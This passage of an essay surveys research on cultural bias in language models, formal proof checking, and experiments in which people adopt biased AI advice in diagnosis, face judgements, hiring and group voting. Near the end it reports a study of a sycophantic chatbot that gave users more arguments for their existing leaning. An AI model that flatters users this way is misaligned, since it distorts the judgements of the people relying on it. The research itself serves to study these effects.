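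The experts' mistake has had no practical consequences so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the method tries every combination unless a formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ letters and clauses, far more than any computer could store. ETH is also an imperfect example of a blind spot, because a model trained on researchers' papers could learn that the question was open. Researchers called ETH a hypothesis and wrote "if ETH is true" in front of their results.

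In May, OpenAI (2026) also announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The mathematician Noga Alon called the answer surprising in a comment that OpenAI published.

People using a proof checker still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. In another of its October results, OpenAI's model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's first formal version of the theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. Szeider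 similarly checked the formal statement about ETH and found it correct.

Tests for computer programs leave more room for error. A phone book program could pass every test and still go wrong when someone adds a number that is already there, if nobody thought to test that case. Training a model on those tests does not push it to handle cases that the people who wrote them missed.

### Questions that only people can judge

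No program can test whether a moral or political view is right, so training has to rely on what people write and which answers they prefer. If a company in ancient Athens had trained a model on Athenian writing and hired citizens to rate its answers, those answers would probably have defended slavery, and the raters would have approved. Collecting more Athenian writing would not have helped, because it would have contained the same error.

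Even in Aristotle's time, some people considered slavery unjust. Aristotle defended it but mentioned their view, so the model could have repeated that view if a user had asked for objections. At a low temperature, it would hardly ever have done so unprompted. It would also have had no equivalent of Lean to show that those few people were right.

Matters that people rarely write about are a different problem, because many of them do have a right answer. In the earlier example, only 25% of the accounts of job changes would express regret, even if there were a million accounts. A survey of everyone who had changed jobs would find the true figure, 40%. A model that had learned elsewhere that unhappy people often keep quiet could warn that the accounts probably understate regret, though it couldn't estimate by how much.

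A survey can't settle a moral question in the same way. Asking every Athenian citizen about slavery would have measured their opinion more accurately without improving it.

### Whose views the text contains

Some groups also write much more than others, at least online and in English, so a model learns more from them. To measure the effect, researchers give models questions from international surveys of people's values and compare the answers with those of people in each country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five GPT models all gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought them closer to that country's answers in 71% to 81% of cases, but did not completely remove their bias toward Western answers.

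*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also found that models matched public opinion well in only a few countries, and that the language of the question strongly affected the answers. Two sisters who ask about caring for their parents, one in Hindi and the other in English, might therefore get different advice.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared the values of eight models with those of six countries. Five of the models were closest to the United States, including DeepSeek-V3, which was made by a Chinese company. Its answers differed from American values by an average of less than 20 points per cultural dimension, while DeepSeek's models were more than 40 points from Chinese values. A company's location is therefore a poor guide to the values its chatbot expresses. But GPT-4 matched every country reasonably well except the United States,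 which is hard to reconcile with the study of five GPT models.

How researchers measure values may explain some of these differences. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeated a well-known method that places countries and models on a cultural map using only ten survey questions. The models had to reply with just a number or option. Such answers can differ from the advice a model gives in its own words, as the pull towards the word "no" showed. Comparing a model with a national average also hides disagreement within the country, so *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) used the full spread of people's answers.

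There is good evidence that many models have favoured a few cultures, but not enough to say how strongly current chatbots do so when giving ordinary advice. Naming a country in the prompt often reduces this favouritism, so it seems to be mostly a default rather than a lack of knowledge. Users still have to realise the default exists before they can ask for something else. Models are more likely to lack knowledge of traditions that people pass on mainly by word of mouth, since there may be too little text about them to learn from.

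Picking the most likely answer can make an imbalance in the sources worse. Suppose 60% of the text about ageing parents presents a care home as a normal choice, and 40% presents it as a failure of duty. A model that always gave the most likely answer would recommend the care home every time. The method that removed mistakes about the year a bridge opened would here remove an opinion that many thoughtful people hold.

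### Comparing one tradition with another

One reply is that a model has processed writing from more traditions than any person could read, so it can compare them and notice inconsistencies that no single author noticed. Some evidence suggests that models have the knowledge to do this. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent different countries internally with how similar people's values in those countries are, according to a survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, depending on the model and method. Geographic distance had a correlation of only 0.25 with the survey, so the models' knowledge probably goes beyond geography.

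Suppose one author argues that people may kill animals for food because animals cannot reason. Another argues that newborn babies have a full right to life, although they cannot reason either. Each author may be consistent, but a reader who agrees with both has to explain why the inability to reason matters in one case and not the other. Philosophers noticed this conflict long ago, but there may be others between books that few people have read together. A model could find them by combining claims, much as Abreu and colleagues' model combined facts.

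Looking for contradictions has an advantage over counting votes, because a contradiction is a problem however many people accept both sides of it. People can also often check it for themselves once someone points it out. But finding a contradiction doesn't settle which claim to give up. One reader might stop eating meat, another might conclude that babies have weaker rights than she thought, and a third might decide that something other than reasoning gives babies their rights. A model that recommends one of these is again relying on judgements it learned from people.

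Comparing traditions also can't expose an assumption that they all share. If our imaginary Athenian company had added writing from Sparta and Persia to its training text, the text would have contained many disagreements about kings, gods and raising children, but probably few about keeping people in bondage, because the Spartans and Persians did that too.

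## When people adopt a model's biases

An Athenian who read our imaginary model's defence of slavery would probably have found nothing to correct, because he grew up with the same assumption. People who ask a chatbot for advice are in a similar position when it makes a common human mistake. They check less than they would without it, and when they do check, the wrong answer looks right to them too.

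### Why a shared error is hard to catch

People mostly recheck answers that seem odd to them, such as a rigged calculator's answer that a grandmother is 114. This catches mistakes they wouldn't make themselves. It fails on the bat-and-ball problem, because someone who already wrongly thinks the ball costs 10 cents is reassured when a chatbot agrees.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong, while a woman working alone would get 200 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, she would also get about 20 of those 100 questions wrong and disagree with the chatbot on the other 80. If they share a bias, she might get 70 of the 100 wrong and disagree on only 30.

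| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's errors that she disagrees with | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Questions on which they agree | 740 | 840 |
| Share of those answers that are right | 97% | 92% |

The shared bias also makes agreement less informative. The chatbot is right 90% of the time, and her agreeing with it should raise her confidence only to 92%. But she can't tell from the agreement whether their mistakes are related, so she may feel as sure as if she had a second, independent opinion.

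### Errors that outlast the adviser

People can also pick up errors from an AI that they would rarely make alone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and the other half learned that mostly light cells did. Some also saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each picture, supposedly from an AI. The labels were right for 50 of the 60 pictures but wrong for all ten with 40% dark cells.

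In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten pictures, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. Two more experiments, with 199 and 197 people, tested what happened when the AI was present for only part of the task. The table shows the share of the 40% pictures that people misclassified.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
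|---|---|---|---|
| Second | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People kept making the AI's mistake after the labels were gone. Vicente and Matute had expected that doing the task alone first would prevent this, but it did not. In the second experiment, 58% of participants with AI said they had noticed it making mistakes, as did 81% of all participants in the third.

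The unassisted phases included five new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 2.9 of them in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for the others. This suggests that some had learned a new rule from the labels. Vicente and Matute also consider that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, but carelessness alone wouldn't push answers in the AI's direction. The second phase came straight after the first, so the experiments can't show whether the error would last even a day.

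It helps to warn people that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such a warning in follow-up experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In one experiment with 198 people, those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the misleading pictures with the AI and 14% afterwards, compared with about 30% and 28% for those who did not. In another, people who had read the warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked alone.

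The wrong labels contradicted what participants could see, and participants followed them about a third of the time or less. In Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender, the wrong answers were ones people find tempting, and those who consulted the chatbot followed them about four times in five. We would expect this difference if errors that people share with the model are harder to catch, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to prove it.

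### Small biases that grow

A bias can also pass from people to an AI and back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

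The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a few switched to "sad", so that 53% were "sad", it learned a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it classified every set as sad. If the faces give no clue to the answer, the more common answer is always the best guess. The same thing happens when a language model always picks its most likely answer.

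Next, 50 new people judged sets of faces, seeing the classifier's answer to each set only after giving their own. Before they saw any of the classifier's answers, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began seeing them, their first answers rose from 50.7% "sad" in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. People who instead saw other people's answers showed no detectable change. The AI label accounted for part of the difference, since people who believed that the classifier's answers came from a person reached only 55.3%.

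Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, although they did not train a second classifier on the new people's answers. Simple arithmetic shows when such a loop would make a bias grow. Suppose people have a bias b, training multiplies it by a, and people who use the AI move a share f of the way from their own bias to the AI's. Their new bias is

(1 − f)b + fab = b[1 + f(a − 1)].

If training doubles the bias and people move 40% of the way toward the AI's bias, each round multiplies theirs by 1.4, and a 3-point bias grows to 8.2 points in three rounds. If training copies the bias, it stays at 3 points. If training halves it, each round multiplies people's bias by 0.8, and it shrinks to 1.5 points in three rounds. So the loop makes people more biased only when the AI exaggerates their bias, and it can make them less biased when developers have reduced the AI's bias.

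The formula leaves out everything else that corrects people's judgments. In the experiment, participants' slight lean towards "sad" disappeared with practice before they encountered the AI. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that the loop nevertheless operates in the real world, because biased advice shapes decisions whose results become training data for the next model. Each step is plausible, but they cite no study that follows one bias through the whole loop.

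Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that generates images from text. When asked for a financial manager, it produced a White man 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing such images, each for 1.5 seconds, and 38% of the time afterward. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

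### Biased hiring advice

Hiring is a harder test because employers have a reason to care who gets the job. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 Americans screen applicants in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. In each, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. One applicant was clearly unqualified, and the other four were about equally qualified. Of those four, two were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Choosing three of those four meant favouring one group, and the researchers recorded which. The table shows the results for well-paid, high-status jobs.

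| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Always for White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Always against them | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly, whichever direction it went. When the bias was extreme, they still followed it about nine times in ten, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues overstate the resistance when they say that people pushed back. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards a strongly biased AI when it favoured non-White applicants for high-status jobs.

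The results also suggest that shared bias doesn't explain everything. If people accept an AI's bias because it matches their own, they should have resisted recommendations that contradicted common stereotypes. But for high-status jobs, they followed those recommendations about as often as ones that matched the stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that the applicants were similar. Someone with four minutes and no good reason to prefer one résumé may sensibly let the AI break the tie. This doesn't harm the employer, but if thousands of employers break ties with the same biased AI, one group gets far fewer interviews.

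Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. They seemed to choose people who defied the stereotype about 13% more often, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

None of these experiments had people talk to a language model. Vicente and Matute used labels they had written in advance, and Glickman and Sharot used an image classifier, simple programmed rules and Stable Diffusion. Wilson and colleagues simulated their recommendations too, but took the moderate bias from tests of three language models. A chatbot would also have given reasons, which might have changed how people responded.

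### Taking over beliefs as well as answers

A chatbot can also influence what people believe long after the conversation. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) use "belief offloading" to mean relying on an AI to form, keep or revise a belief. Their three conditions are that the person holds the belief at least partly because of what the AI said, reasons or acts on it, and still relies on it later.

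In one of their examples, someone asks a chatbot to help word a message to a partner about a problem in the relationship. Help with the wording is ordinary cognitive offloading, but the chatbot also remarks that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. Because of this remark, the user starts an argument, comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them, and interprets later events the same way. The remark has changed several of the user's beliefs, and checking the wording of the message would not have revealed the problem.

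Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which a person has the AI collect arguments but decides for herself what to believe. The distinction is useful but hard to apply, because the AI's choice of arguments also affects her decision, and she may feel she made up her own mind either way. Their conditions would also cover much of what people learn from teachers and friends. They reply that an AI generates and frames a claim the person would not have produced alone, but a persuasive friend does that too. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often people take over beliefs from chatbots or how long they keep them.

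Scale is a clearer difference from a friend, since most users rely on the same few chatbots, as Guingrich and colleagues point out.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

Advice that makes each person more accurate can make a group less accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

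P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101.

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. The result is more than 99.9%. On average about 71 people are right, and that number is extremely unlikely to fall to 50. This is an example of the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem.

Now suppose that all 101 people follow one adviser that is right 90% of the time. Each person improves from 70% to 90%, but the majority is also right only 90% of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes. Over 1,000 questions, the majority would go from almost no mistakes to about 100.

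The group can lose its advantage even if most people still think for themselves. The table shows what happens when some people copy the adviser and the rest vote independently.

| People who copy the adviser | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.3% |
| 30 | 94% |
| 40 | 90% |
| 101 | 90% |

When the adviser is wrong, the 40 people who copy it also vote for the wrong answer. The majority is then rarely right, because that would take 51 correct votes from the other 61 people, who average about 43.

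These figures assume that people's mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on a question doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Real people's mistakes often aren't independent, because people read the same news, went to similar schools, talk to each other and find the same wrong answers tempting. In the extreme case, all 101 people know the answers to the same 70% of questions and make the same mistake on the rest. Their majority is then right only 70% of the time, and following the adviser raises that to 90%.

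A majority can do worse than its members. If each person had a 45% chance of answering a question right, as might happen with the bat and the ball, a majority of 101 independent voters would be right only about 16% of the time. So a shared adviser does the most damage to a group whose members would otherwise make different mistakes, and it can help a group whose members already make the same mistakes. Asking several chatbots restores some of the lost independence only if they make different mistakes.

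### A model of people and AI changing together

The group calculation holds people's abilities fixed, but those could change too. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, describe how they might. Their model has three variables: fluid reasoning (X), which is the ability to handle new problems, accumulated knowledge (Y), and the capability of machines (Z). Without AI, the human variables change each year at the rates

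change in X = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

change in Y = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X.

Reasoning helps people gain knowledge, and knowledge helps them reason. On a scale like IQ, X settles at about 88 and Y at about 105. As Z rises relative to human ability, AI changes the numbers that multiply X and Y.

In one case, AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. The first effect is at most half the size of the original coefficient. The table shows where people end up for different limits on the second effect.

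| Largest boost to learning | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 | −4.1 | Decline |
| 70% | −2.1 | +3.4 | Mixed |
| 120% | +2.3 | +12.2 | Improvement |

Both abilities decline if the proportional boost is smaller than the harm, and both improve if it is more than 1.89 times as large. At more extreme settings, the stable state disappears if AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough. If AI makes knowledge hinder reasoning, the two can rise and fall in a cycle lasting about 31 years.

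Jolakoski and colleagues chose the sizes of AI's effects to see what would follow, because nobody has the long-term data to estimate them, so none of these results is a forecast. They also assume that machine capability adjusts much faster than people do, that human and machine ability fit on one scale, and that a single pair of numbers can represent everyone. The model shows that the same AI could in principle lead to decline or improvement, depending on how people use it. It includes loss of ability but has no variable for bias, so it can't show people learning a machine's mistakes.

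### When advice reduces error

The mechanism that spreads an AI's errors can also spread its right answers. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they were not copying it. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pushed their estimates up by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the researchers measured equally large effects from both.

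Real language models can help as well. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a model's analysis. Some said they had deferred to it as an expert, so the improvement came partly from trust that would have misled them if the analysis had been wrong.

The largest of these tests, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that it would push people further apart.

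Instead, the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because the chatbot still mentioned facts and objections that people had missed. On questions with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile. Even a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

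Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. That chatbot had instructions to argue against the theories, and one with instructions to argue for them might be persuasive too.

But people don't always do what a persuasive chatbot suggests. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, discuss it with another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donated about the same amount in all three cases. People may resist advice more when they are spending their own money and already know what they care about than when they are choosing between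 similar résumés from strangers.

The good results are strongest where the AI knew something that people did not, and they provide less evidence about biases that people and AI share. Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure compares people who lean in opposite directions, so it would not detect a chatbot that moved both groups in the same wrong direction. Their accuracy measure could detect this, but only on questions with a known answer. A fairer test could use questions that most people get wrong in the same way, and compare a chatbot that makes that mistake with one that is wrong equally often but makes mistakes people rarely make.
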